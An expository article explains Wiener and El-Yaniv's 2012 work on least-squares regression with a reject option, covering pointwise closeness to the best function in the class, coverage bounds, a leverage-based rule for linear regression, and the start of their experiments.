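# Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function: Wiener and El-Yaniv on regression with a reject option

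## From classifiers that abstain to regressors that abstain

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and location. A learning algorithm fits a function to a finite sample of past cases and then applies it to new ones. Classical theory shows that, given enough data, the average error of the fitted function approaches that of the best function the algorithm could have chosen. This result does not establish how far apart the two functions may be at any particular input.

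Wiener and El-Yaniv (2012) showed in *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* that a least-squares regressor that may abstain can, with high probability, match the best function to within a user-set tolerance at each input where it makes a prediction. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

Ran El-Yaniv is a professor of computer science at the Technion in Haifa. Yair Wiener was his doctoral student there and gave his thesis seminar in June 2013. Their paper appeared at the 2012 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). The proceedings list Wiener first, but the PDF lists El-Yaniv first.

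### The best function in the class

Pairs (x, y) of an input and a numerical outcome come independently from one unknown distribution P, and the learner sees m of them. It must choose a function from a fixed collection F, the hypothesis class, which might hold all linear functions of the inputs. The loss of a prediction f(x) is its squared error, and the risk of f is the loss to expect on a fresh pair:

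R(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²]

Computing this would require knowing P. The learner can compute only the average loss on its sample, the training error:

R̂(f) = (1/m) · Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The best regressor, f*, is the function in the class F with the lowest risk. The fitted regressor, f̂, also called the empirical risk minimizer, is the function in F with the lowest training error. For linear functions, f̂ is the ordinary least-squares fit.

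The "optimal regression function" of the title is f*, the function in F with the lowest squared error. It is easily confused with the conditional mean, which statisticians often call the "regression function". The conditional mean is the average outcome among all cases with a given input, and it has the lowest squared error of any function, inside or outside F. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, the mean outcome at x is x², and F contains only straight lines. Then f* is the line x − 1/6. At x = 0 it predicts −1/6, although the conditional mean is 0, and a regressor that tracked f* perfectly would make the same mistake however much data it had.

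The approximation error of the class is how much worse f* does than the best possible predictor. The estimation error is the further loss from having learned f̂ instead of f*, and abstention in this line of work is meant to reduce only this second error. Wiener (2013), in *Theoretical Foundations of Selective Prediction*, described the goal as reducing the estimation error to any desired level by abstaining on enough of the domain.

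### Predicting on part of the domain

A selective regressor is a pair (f, g). The first member is an ordinary regressor from F, and the second is a selection function that takes the value 1 or 0 at each input. Where g(x) = 1 the output is f(x), and where g(x) = 0 the output is "reject". The coverage of the pair is the probability that it predicts on a random input:

Φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

Its selective risk is the expected loss on accepted inputs:

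R(f, g) = E[(f(x) − y)² · g(x)] / Φ(f, g)

If the risk were not divided by coverage, a regressor could lower it simply by rejecting more inputs. Even with the division, a guarantee of accuracy is of little use without a guarantee of coverage, since a rule that rejects everything never makes an error.

The property that Wiener and El-Yaniv were after makes no reference to averages. They called a selective regressor ε-pointwise optimal if

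|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ε for every x with g(x) = 1

To see how much more this demands, take a regressor that equals f* on 99% of inputs and is off by 1 on the rest. Its mean squared distance from f* is only 0.01, but with ε = 0.1 it fails the definition unless g rejects the inputs where the regressor is off.

On the accepted inputs, the condition ensures that the root-mean-square error of f exceeds that of f* by at most ε. That error can still be large, because the condition does not involve the outcome y. Where outcomes scatter widely around their mean, f* itself makes large errors, and so does any regressor that stays close to it.

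### Abstention in classification

The reject option comes from classification, where the output is a label rather than a number. C. K. Chow proposed it in 1957 for character recognition, and Chow (1970), *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow assumed that the distribution is fully known, so the probability of every label is known at every input. The best policy is then to reject an input whenever the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.1, the classifier should answer only where some label has a probability of at least 0.9.

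Chow's rule rejects inputs that are inherently ambiguous. A classifier that learns from a sample may also need to abstain because it has seen too little data to know what the best classifier would answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) isolates this second reason by assuming that there is no noise and that some hypothesis in the class labels every input correctly. Each training example rules out the hypotheses that mislabel it, but never the correct one. The classifier answers only where all the remaining hypotheses agree, so its answers are certain to be correct, not just correct with high probability.

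In a simple example, each hypothesis labels a number positive if it lies above some cutoff. If the largest negative example is 3 and the smallest positive example is 5, the true cutoff lies between them. The classifier abstains on numbers in that gap and labels all others.

No other rule that guarantees zero error can accept more inputs than this one. At any further input two surviving hypotheses disagree, and either of them could be the correct one. The open question was how much the rule leaves to answer. For a finite class of |F| hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is no less than

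1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 99.3%. Coverage can be far lower for infinite classes. Wiener and El-Yaniv constructed a case with linear classifiers where the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. The surviving classifiers then agree only on two polygons with corners on the arcs, and the arcs lie outside these polygons except at isolated points. The classifier therefore has to reject practically every input, whatever the sample size. They did obtain a coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of normal distributions.

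They also found a way to apply the rule without listing every classifier that fits the training data, since there may be infinitely many. To decide about an input x, the method adds x to the training set with a positive label and checks whether some linear classifier still fits every example. It then repeats the check with a negative label instead. If both attempts succeed, the data don't determine the label of x, and the classifier rejects x.

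This scheme fails when the data are noisy, because there may be no hypothesis that fits the whole sample, and even the best one makes mistakes. The 2010 paper ended with the question of what could replace perfection in that case. The following year, El-Yaniv and Wiener proposed in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, on the inputs it accepts, the classifier should do as well as the best hypothesis in the class. "Agnostic" means that the theory does not assume the class contains a correct hypothesis.

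To achieve this, they kept every hypothesis whose training error is within a fixed margin of the lowest. Standard results bound the gap between training error and true error for all hypotheses at once. With high probability, the best hypothesis therefore has a training error within twice that bound of the lowest, so a margin of that size retains it. The selective classifier answers only where all the retained hypotheses agree, so it gives the same label as the best one, whether or not that label is correct. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) later named this property pointwise competitiveness in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*.

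The 2011 rule abstains for a different reason than Chow's. Consider an input whose label is positive 60% of the time. At a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule always rejects it. The 2011 rule accepts it once the data establish that the best classifier in the class labels it positive, and the prediction is then wrong 40% of the time.

In practice, El-Yaniv and Wiener could not run the 2011 rule exactly, because it requires finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard when labels are noisy. They approximated it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers. For each test input, they forced the classifier to give the opposite label and measured how much the training error rose. A small rise meant that the training sample provided little evidence about that input's label, which made the input an early candidate for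 rejection. They compared this method with the common practice of rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary, using six medical datasets with 100 training examples each. Their method did better on five and was statistically indistinguishable on the sixth. On the Pima dataset, boundary-based rejection did not get the error below 8% at any rejection rate, whereas their method brought it down to zero as rejection increased. These results support the approximation, but the theorem covers only the exact rule.

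### From labels to numbers

Wiener and El-Yaniv wrote that the reject option was "only scarcely and anecdotally mentioned" in work on regression, and they cited two examples. One was Kégl's *Robust Regression by Boosting the Median* (2003), whose algorithm combines many simple regressors through a weighted median. According to Wiener and El-Yaniv, the paper considered a few rejection mechanisms, which acted on the combined prediction, the individual regressors, or both.

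The other example came from biochemistry. In *Machine learning integration for predicting the effect of single amino acid substitutions*, Özen, Gönen and colleagues (2009) predicted how much a single mutation raises or lowers a protein's stability. They judged their regressors largely by whether they got the sign right. Many of the true values lie close to zero, where a small error flips the sign, so they set one threshold below zero and one above it and rejected every prediction in between. They chose the thresholds with the lowest total penalty on held-out data, penalizing a wrong sign more than a rejection. Regression with this option produced fewer false positives, which were harmful mutations predicted to be stabilizing.

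That rule is sensible for getting signs right, but it depends only on the predicted value. It discards a prediction near zero even if the data determine it precisely, and it keeps a large prediction even if almost no evidence supports it. Wiener and El-Yaniv wanted the reverse, so they built on their 2011 strategy, which collects all the functions in F with low training error and predicts where they agree. Two parts of that strategy do not carry over to real-valued outputs.

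The first was the definition of agreement. Classifiers with two possible labels agree over large regions, but two different straight lines meet in one point at most. A collection of lines that fit the sample about equally well therefore has almost no points where all of them agree exactly, and a regressor that required exact agreement would reject nearly everything. Wiener and El-Yaniv instead required only that every function in the low-error set lie within ε of f̂ at the input in question. This weakens the guarantee from giving the same answer as the best function to coming within ε of it. The tolerance ε is in the units of the outcome, and a smaller ε means more rejections.

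The second was how training error is related to true error. A classifier's loss on a single case is either 0 or 1, so a fixed margin between the two errors made sense in 2011. Squared error is unbounded if the outcomes are. A rare, extreme outcome can dominate a function's true risk yet be absent from the sample, so no fixed margin is safe. Following common practice for unbounded losses, Wiener and El-Yaniv bounded the ratio of the two errors instead of their difference. They left the choice of bound open, so any known bound of this form would work, and cited published examples. They had also derived all the results with additive margins for bounded losses, but deferred that version to a longer paper. With the ratio form, the cutoff for the low-error set is a multiple of the training error of f̂, so more functions stay in the set when F fits the sample badly than when it fits well.

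## When the method predicts and what it guarantees

The method takes a sample of m cases, a hypothesis class F, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. It also needs a number σ, the risk-bound factor, which limits how far training error and true error can drift apart. El-Yaniv and Wiener defined σ by two inequalities. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for every function f in F at once:

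R(f) ≤ σ · R̂(f)  and  R̂(f) ≤ σ · R(f)

If σ = 1.01, for example, no function in F has a true error more than 1% above its training error, or the reverse. The value of σ depends on m, δ and F, and the method uses the value for a failure probability of δ/4. It then works in three steps:

1. Fit f̂ to the sample.
2. Form the low-error set G, which contains every f in F with R̂(f) ≤ σ² · R̂(f̂).
3. At a new input x, predict f̂(x) if every function in G is within ε of f̂(x). Otherwise reject.

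Wiener and El-Yaniv called this a strategy, not an algorithm, because G usually contains infinitely many functions and step 3 gives no way of checking them all. For linear regression, they found an exact way to do this check without examining each function.

For example, suppose F contains the lines through the origin, f(x) = bx, x² averages 1 in the sample, and the fitted slope b̂ has a training error of 1. Any other slope b then has a training error of 1 + (b − b̂)². With σ = 1.01, G contains the slopes within √(1.01² − 1) ≈ 0.142 of b̂, so at an input x the predictions in G extend 0.142·|x| to either side of f̂(x). With ε = 0.1, the method predicts where |x| is below about 0.705 and rejects inputs further from zero.

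### Why accepted predictions are close to f*

The closeness guarantee needs only one fact, that G contains f*. This follows from a chain of three inequalities:

R̂(f*) ≤ σ · R(f*) ≤ σ · R(f̂) ≤ σ² · R̂(f̂)

The outer two inequalities come from the definition of σ, applied to f* on the left and to f̂ on the right. The middle one holds because no function in F has a lower true error than f*. Each of the two bounds in the definition fails with probability at most δ/4, so the whole chain holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The inequality between its two ends is the condition for f* to be in G.

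At an accepted input x, every function in G is within ε of f̂. Since f* is in G, |f̂(x) − f*(x)| < ε.

The guarantee holds at all accepted inputs at once. It can fail only if an unlucky sample leaves f* outside G, which is settled before the first prediction. A million predictions therefore share one risk of failure, whereas 95% confidence intervals computed separately at each input would each carry their own.

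El-Yaniv and Wiener stated this lemma for convex classes, but the argument never uses convexity. Convexity matters for coverage.

### Why the rejected share shrinks

To bound the share of rejected inputs, Wiener and El-Yaniv first showed that all functions in G are close to f* on average. They then considered the share of inputs on which such functions can still differ by ε.

Take any f in F and compare its risk with that of f*. Expanding the squares gives

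R(f) − R(f*) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + 2 · E[(f*(x) − y)(f(x) − f*(x))]

If the last expectation could be negative, a function might be far from f* and still have almost the same risk. Convexity rules this out. A class is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member, so F contains the function reached by moving a small fraction t of the way from f* to f. That move changes the risk by 2t times the last expectation, plus t² times the mean squared distance. When t is small enough the t² part is negligible, so a negative expectation would produce a function in F with a lower risk than f*, which is impossible. Hence

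E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] ≤ R(f) − R(f*)

A function whose risk is within r² of the minimum is therefore within a root-mean-square distance r of f*.

This can fail badly without convexity. Suppose F contains only the constants −1 and 1, and the outcomes average 0.01. The two risks differ by just 0.04, although the squared distance between the functions is 4. Both constants stay in G, and the method rejects every input, until σ is very close to 1. Classifiers cannot be averaged in this way, so Wiener and El-Yaniv had to assume a condition on the noise for the corresponding step in classification. The condition holds, for instance, when the probability of a positive label stays a fixed distance away from 1/2.

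Membership of G depends on training error, so the argument has to get from there to true error. For any f in G, R(f) is at most σ · R̂(f), which is at most σ · R̂(f̂) + σ(σ² − 1) · R̂(f̂). Since R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*) ≤ σ · R(f*), the term σ · R̂(f̂) is at most σ² · R(f*). Subtracting R(f*) gives

R(f) − R(f*) ≤ (σ² − 1) · (R(f*) + σ · R̂(f̂))

Let r be the square root of the right-hand side. Every function in G then lies in the ball of radius r around f*, which is the set of functions in F within root-mean-square distance r of f*.

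Functions in a small ball can still differ sharply at some inputs. The ε-disagreement coefficient, θ_ε, measures how common those inputs are. Each radius r gives a ratio: the probability that some pair of functions in the ball differs by at least ε at a random input, divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of this ratio over all r > 0. El-Yaniv and Wiener adapted it from Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient for classifiers, a standard tool in active learning, where the learner chooses which cases to have labelled.

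If the method rejects x, some function in G differs from f̂ by at least ε there. Both functions are in the ball, so x is one of the inputs that θ_ε counts, and the probability of such inputs is at most θ_ε · r. This gives the coverage guarantee:

Φ(f̂, g) ≥ 1 − θ_ε · √[(σ² − 1) · (R(f*) + σ · R̂(f̂))]

By the theorem, this bound and the closeness guarantee hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is in fact at least 1 − δ/2, because both proofs use the same two bounds, each at level δ/4. If θ_ε is finite, the guaranteed coverage approaches 1 as σ approaches 1.

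The formula contains R(f*), which nobody can observe, though El-Yaniv and Wiener remarked that it is a constant. It can also be replaced by the upper bound σ · R̂(f̂), since R(f*) ≤ R(f̂) ≤ σ · R̂(f̂) whenever the bounds hold.

### The coverage bound for linear functions

El-Yaniv and Wiener did not work out θ_ε for any class. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, bounds θ_ε for linear functions f(x) = w·x with d coefficients, assuming that the second-moment matrix S = E[xxᵀ] is invertible.

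If f is within root-mean-square distance r of f*, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ r · √(xᵀS⁻¹x)

Two functions in the ball can therefore differ by at most twice that amount, and they can differ by ε only where xᵀS⁻¹x ≥ ε²/(4r²). The average of xᵀS⁻¹x over all inputs is exactly d. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the probability of such inputs is at most 4dr²/ε². It is also at most 1. Dividing by r leaves the smaller of 4dr/ε² and 1/r, which is largest where the two are equal, at r = ε/(2√d). Therefore

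θ_ε ≤ 2√d / ε

Some distributions attain this value, for example independent features that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose d = 2, ε = 1, and the true error of f* and the training error of f̂ are both 1. The theorem guarantees a coverage of about 0.43 with σ = 1.01 and about 0.82 with σ = 1.001. With ε = 0.1, the bound is negative for both values of σ, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep the same guarantee when ε is ten times smaller, σ − 1 must be about a hundred times smaller.

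Part of this weakness comes from the coefficient, which forces a bound proportional to r. For linear functions, the rejected share is at most 4dr²/ε², which is much smaller than that bound when r is small. Using this expression directly raises the two guarantees at ε = 1 to about 0.68 and 0.97, but those at ε = 0.1 remain empty.

The method can accept many inputs even when the theorem guarantees nothing. In the earlier example of lines through the origin, the guarantee is empty at σ = 1.01 and ε = 0.1, but the method accepts about 52% of inputs if x has a standard normal distribution. Users can also estimate coverage without the theorem by counting how many fresh inputs the method accepts, even if they don't know the outcomes.

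In *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020) used the same Markov argument for a closely related coefficient. Their coefficient also measures where functions near f* differ from f* by more than a given amount, but it divides by the squared radius, and for linear functions it is at most d under any distribution. They wrote that this kind of coefficient was new to their knowledge, and they did not cite the 2012 paper. They noted that the version for discrete choices is bounded for linear classes only under sufficiently regular distributions. Similarly, Wiener and El-Yaniv noted that the classification coefficient is infinite for many classes and distributions. The tolerance ε makes regression easier in this respect, because linear functions that are close on average can disagree by a fixed amount only at rare, extreme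 inputs.

The coefficient can still be infinite for a richer class. If F contains every function on an interval with values between −1 and 1, then changing f* on a tiny stretch around any point gives another member of F that is very close to f*. So for every input, even the smallest ball around f* contains a function that differs greatly from f* there.

### How close to 1 σ can get

For linear functions, σ tends to 1 under mild conditions. The true error is a quadratic function of the coefficients, determined by the second moments of the inputs and the outcome, and the training error is the same function with sample moments in their place. If the second moments are finite, the sample moments converge to the true ones, and the ratio of the two errors converges to 1 for all linear functions at once. The speed of convergence depends on how extreme the data can be. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic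 analysis of random matrices* (2010) treats the underlying problem, matrices with independent rows, for both light-tailed and heavy-tailed data.

For other classes, El-Yaniv and Wiener cited published bounds, including those of the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, later examined bounds of this type and concluded that the proofs in two of Vapnik's books seemed incorrect. They gave full proofs, assuming that the loss has a bounded moment of some order greater than 1. For squared error, this means that the prediction error has a bounded moment of some order greater than 2.

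Values of σ like 1.01 require a lot of data. For a single function whose errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the training error on m examples has a standard deviation of √(2/m) relative to the true error. With δ = 0.05, the training error must be at most 1% above the true error with a probability of 98.75%, which takes about 100,000 examples. For σ = 1.001, it takes about 10 million. These are minimums because σ has to cover every function in F.

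The method needs so much data because it bounds the errors of f* and f̂ separately, although the two rise and fall together on the same sample. Suppose the true relation is linear with two coefficients and a constant noise variance of 1. With 100,000 examples, the training error of f* is on average only 0.00002 above that of f̂. But with σ = 1.01, G includes functions whose training error is up to about 0.02 above that of f̂, which is a thousand times the average difference.

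Foster and colleagues used a much narrower margin for contextual bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. They kept the functions whose total, rather than average, squared error was within a slowly growing amount of the minimum. Their analysis assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the class contains the true mean reward, neither of which Wiener and El-Yaniv assumed.

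### Where the guarantee breaks down

No finite σ exists if some function f in F fits the training data exactly but has positive true error, because the definition would then require R(f) ≤ σ · 0. This excludes interpolating models, such as linear regression with as many features as examples, or a neural network large enough to reproduce noisy training data perfectly.

If the method is run on such a class anyway, it can accept inputs where its predictions are far from those of f*. For example, if the class is all straight lines and the sample is two noisy points with different inputs, the fitted line f̂ passes through both points. Its training error R̂(f̂) is then 0, and so is σ² · R̂(f̂) for any σ. No other line has zero training error, so G contains only f̂. The method therefore accepts every input at every tolerance, even though f̂ may be far from f*.

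The version with additive margins avoids multiplying by zero, but it is still of little use for interpolating models. Its margin would have to be at least as large as the interpolating function's true error, and G would then usually be too large for the method to accept many inputs.

The bounds that supply σ also assume independent draws from one distribution. Repeated measurements of the same patients are not independent, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. A σ calculated from the number of rows would be too small, and f* could fall outside G without any warning.

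### Close to f* is not the same as accurate

Even when every condition holds, f̂ can be as inaccurate as f*, plus up to ε. To see why, write the error f̂(x) − y on accepted inputs as the sum of f̂(x) − f*(x) and f*(x) − y. The root-mean-square size of a sum is at most the sum of the root-mean-square sizes, and f̂(x) − f*(x) is always smaller than ε there. So

√R(f̂, g) ≤ √R(f*, g) + ε

If f* has a mean squared error of 1 on the accepted inputs and ε = 0.1, then f̂ has a mean squared error of at most 1.21 on those inputs. The error of f* on the accepted inputs, R(f*, g), can be higher than its overall error, R(f*), but is at most R(f*) divided by the coverage.

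Fitting straight lines to a parabola shows how rejection behaves when F is badly chosen. X is now uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = X² with no noise. The best line is the constant 1/3, which has a mean squared error of about 0.089 and is wrong by 1/3 at x = 0.

This is also the input the method accepts most readily. The lines in G differ least in the middle of the data, and in a large sample their spread at x is proportional to √(1 + 3x²). As ε increases, the accepted region grows outwards from 0. The table below gives the results for σ = 1.01, assuming the sample is large enough that f̂ and f* are practically equal.

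| Tolerance ε | Accepted inputs | Coverage | Mean squared error on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | all | 100% | 0.089 |
| 0.06 | \|x\| < 0.58 | 58% | 0.059 |
| 0.043 | \|x\| < 0.11 | 11% | 0.109 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.09 to 0.06 lowers the error, because the method rejects inputs at the ends of the interval, where the constant fits worst. Tightening it further raises the error above its level without rejection. All of this error comes from the choice of F. The method also does not avoid inputs with noisy outcomes, unlike later methods that reject by conditional variance.

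The closeness guarantee also applies to inputs outside the range of the training data, where f* may be useless. With σ = 1.001 and ε = 0.1, the method in this example accepts x = 3. It predicts about 1/3 there, but the outcome is 9 if Y = X² still holds.

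## Computing the rule for linear regression, and the experiments

The strategy decides whether to predict at an input x by comparing f̂ with every function in the low-error set G. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that two functions are enough to make this decision, and that for linear regression a formula gives both.

### Two fits instead of infinitely many

The two functions are constrained fits, meaning that each has the lowest training error among the functions in F that take a given value at x. The value is f̂(x) + ε for one fit and f̂(x) − ε for the other. The method rejects x if either fit has a training error of at most σ² · R̂(f̂). Otherwise it predicts.

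Half of the proof is immediate. A constrained fit within the limit belongs to G and differs from f̂ by exactly ε at x, so the strategy must reject x.

The other half shows that if some function in G differs from f̂ by at least ε at x, then at least one of the two constrained fits is also in G. Suppose f is in G and f(x) = f̂(x) + a, where a is at least ε. A mixture that gives f a weight of ε/a and f̂ the rest equals f̂(x) + ε at x. If f is 0.4 above f̂ at x and ε = 0.1, for example, the mixture is one quarter f and three quarters f̂. The mixture belongs to F because F is convex. Squared error is also convex, so the mixture's training error is at most the same weighted average of the two functions' training errors, neither of which exceeds σ² · R̂(f̂). The constrained fit's training error is no higher than the mixture's, so the constrained fit is in G too. The same argument works for functions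 below f̂ at x.

This shortcut needs F to be convex. For example, if F contains only the constants −1 and 1, with f̂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, no function in F takes the value 1.1 or 0.9, so there are no constrained fits to check. But the strategy still rejects every input if G contains both constants.

The lemma holds for any convex loss, provided the constrained problem can be solved efficiently. El-Yaniv and Wiener named regularized regression, kernel regression and other convex losses as plausible extensions. In their 2011 classification paper, they forced labels in the same way and called the resulting rise in training error the "disbelief index".

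### A bound for each input

The two-fit check gives a yes or no for one value of ε. To compare many levels of coverage, it is more useful to know how far f* could be from f̂ at each input. Let f̂_{ε,x} be the constrained fit that takes the value f̂(x) + ε at x, where ε may be negative. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ/2, for every x,

|f*(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ sup { |ε| : R̂(f̂_{ε,x}) ≤ σ² · R̂(f̂) }

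The right-hand side is the most the prediction at x can change while the training error stays within the limit. The bound holds because f* is in G with at least this probability, and no member of G differs from f̂ at x by more than the right-hand side.

A second lemma makes this distance easy to find by showing that the extra training error grows at least in proportion to the push. If raising the prediction at x by 1 adds 0.2 to the training error, then raising it by 0.5 adds at most 0.1. Once a push in one direction takes the training error over the limit, every larger push in that direction does too, so a program can find the crossing point by trial and error.

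With a bound for every input, users can sort the inputs by their bounds and choose the tolerance afterwards. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the bounds hold for all inputs at once and don't depend on the tolerance.

### The formula for linear functions

Let X be the matrix whose m rows are the training inputs, y the column of outcomes and β̂ the least-squares coefficients. The prediction at a new input x0, written as a row, is x0β̂. To move this prediction by ε at the lowest cost in training error, the coefficients must change from β̂ to β̂ + Kε, where

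K = (XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ · (x0(XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ)⁺

The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The formula is standard, and Pollock's *Restricted Least-Squares Regression* derives it with a Lagrange multiplier for the case where XᵀX is invertible.

The residuals of a least-squares fit are orthogonal to every column of X. When El-Yaniv and Wiener expanded the sum of squared residuals for the new coefficients, the cross term therefore vanished:

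‖Xβ̂ + XKε − y‖² = ‖Xβ̂ − y‖² + ε² · ‖XK‖²

The constrained fit is at the edge of G when this sum equals σ² · ‖Xβ̂ − y‖². Solving for ε gives their bound for linear regression. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every x0,

|f*(x0) − f̂(x0)| ≤ (‖Xβ̂ − y‖ / ‖XK‖) · √(σ² − 1)

Moving the prediction up or down by the same amount raises the training error equally, so a single calculation replaces the two constrained fits. XᵀX needs to be inverted only once for all test inputs.

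### Why outcomes do not affect the ranking

El-Yaniv and Wiener left the bound in this form. The following simplification is not in their paper. Let h be the leverage of the new input:

h = x0(XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ

If h is positive, K equals (XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ / h. Multiplying a matrix by its pseudoinverse on both sides gives back the pseudoinverse, so

‖XK‖² = x0(XᵀX)⁺(XᵀX)(XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ / h² = h / h² = 1/h

The norm ‖XK‖ is therefore 1/√h, and the bound becomes

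|f*(x0) − f̂(x0)| ≤ ‖Xβ̂ − y‖ · √h · √(σ² − 1)

This agrees with the general formula for constrained regression in *Restricted LS* (2018). With one constraint, that formula implies that moving the prediction by ε adds ε²/h to the sum of squared residuals.

For a given training set, the first and last factors are the same at every test input, so only the leverage varies. Leverage depends only on the inputs, as UT Austin's *Inference for Multiple Linear Regression* notes. The method would therefore rank a set of houses in the same order whether it was predicting their prices or their heating costs. Users could rank the inputs before measuring any outcomes, which suits El-Yaniv and Wiener's idea of using the bound to decide which outcomes to measure. The outcomes affect only the size of the bounds, and therefore how many inputs meet a given tolerance.

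For a straight line with an intercept, the leverage at x is

h = 1/m + (x − x̄)² / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs. It is lowest at the mean and grows with distance from it. With several features, leverage also takes account of how they vary together. The textbook *Applied Linear Statistical Models* warns that a case can lie within the range of each feature separately and still be far from the region that the data cover jointly. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training sample. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean, but in a model with an intercept the bound is about 3.2 times as large at (1, −1), a combination that rarely occurs in such data.

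The formula can fail if the training inputs leave some coefficient undetermined. Suppose one feature is 0 in all 30 training cases but 1 in a new case. Its coefficient can then take any value without changing the training error, so the functions in G can predict any value for the new case. The formula, computed with the pseudoinverse, leaves the feature out and can still give a modest bound. The theorem is still correct, because no finite σ is valid for such a sample if the feature is sometimes 1 in the population. But a program that only ranks inputs by the formula would not detect the problem.

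### An example with five points

Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the outcomes are −1.8, −1.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 2.2. The least-squares line is y = x, and its squared residuals sum to 0.14. The leverage at x is 0.2 + x²/10.

With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the bound is √0.14 · √h · √0.21, or about 0.171 · √h. It is below 0.1 where h is below about 0.34, so the method accepts only inputs with |x| below about 1.18.

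The constrained fits lead to the same decisions. A line is in G if its squared residuals sum to at most 1.21 · 0.14 = 0.1694. To check x = 0, the method forces the line through 0.1 instead of 0 at that input. The best such line is y = x + 0.1, whose residuals are 0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. Their squares sum to 0.19, which is over the limit. Forcing the line through −0.1 also gives 0.19, so the method accepts x = 0.

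At x = 3, the line must pass through 3.1 instead of 3. The best such line is roughly y = 0.018 + 1.027x. Its squared residuals sum to only 0.149, which is within the limit, so the method rejects x = 3. A small tilt of the line changes the prediction at 3 a lot but barely changes the fit to the five points.

| Input x | Leverage | Bound on the distance to f* | Squared residuals of each constrained fit | Decision at ε = 0.1 |
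|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.190 | accept |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.094 | 0.173 | accept |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.157 | reject |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.180 | 0.149 | reject |

The method rejects x = 2, even though it is a training input, because a single noisy outcome at the end of the range doesn't determine the line there.

Doubling every residual would double every bound without changing the order of the inputs. Even the bound at x = 0 would then be 0.153, so the method would reject everything at this tolerance.

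### Comparison with the textbook confidence interval

Statisticians have long had an interval for the average outcome at a given input. According to Penn State's *Confidence Interval for the Mean Response*, it extends on either side of the prediction by

t · √(MSE · h)

Here t is a multiplier set by the confidence level, and MSE is the sum of squared residuals divided by m − p, where p is the number of coefficients. The interval's width is proportional to √h, so ranking inputs by width gives the same order as ranking them by El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound. In one of Penn State's examples, latitude predicts skin cancer mortality across 49 American states, whose average latitude is 39.5 degrees. The 95% interval spans 11 deaths per 10 million people at 40 degrees north and 29.9 at 28 degrees. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound would also be about 2.7 times as large at 28 degrees.

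That interval covers one input at a time. A closer relative is the Scheffé band, which covers all inputs at once, as their bound does. Johns Hopkins' *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals* gives its half-width, which can be written as

‖Xβ̂ − y‖ · √h · √(pF / (m − p))

where F is a critical value of the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. This is the bound for linear regression with pF/(m − p) in place of σ² − 1. The band comes from an ellipsoid of plausible coefficients centred on β̂. For linear functions the low-error set G is an ellipsoid with the same centre and shape, and only its size differs.

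Because the two formulas match, each confidence level corresponds to a value of σ. With five points and two coefficients, the 95% band has σ ≈ 2.71. In the example, its half-width at x = 0 is 0.42, compared with 0.077 for σ = 1.1. If the errors are normal, a band with σ = 1.1 contains the whole true line only about 25% of the time.

In large samples, the textbook band is much narrower than the bound. With 100,000 examples and two coefficients, the 95% band corresponds to σ ≈ 1.00003. El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory requires a σ of at least about 1.01 at that sample size, so the bound is about 18 times as wide as the band.

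The textbook band requires more assumptions in return. The average outcome must be a linear function of the inputs, and the errors must be independent and normal with equal variances. Penn State notes that the errors can depart substantially from normality if the sample is large. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound allows the true relation to be curved and the noise to vary from input to input, but it limits only the distance to f*, not to the average outcome.

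### Experiments on real data

Wiener and El-Yaniv tested the ranking on regression datasets from the collection that accompanies LIBSVM, a software library for support vector machines. They used 10 of the 14 datasets, leaving out two with fewer than 200 cases and two with more than 150,000 features. They published results for five.

In each trial, Wiener and El-Yaniv drew 30 training cases and 200 separate test cases at random and fitted an ordinary least-squares regressor. To reach a given coverage, they accepted the test cases with the lowest bounds. The baseline used the same regressor but rejected test cases starting with those furthest from their nearest training input. They averaged the results over 200 trials for each dataset.

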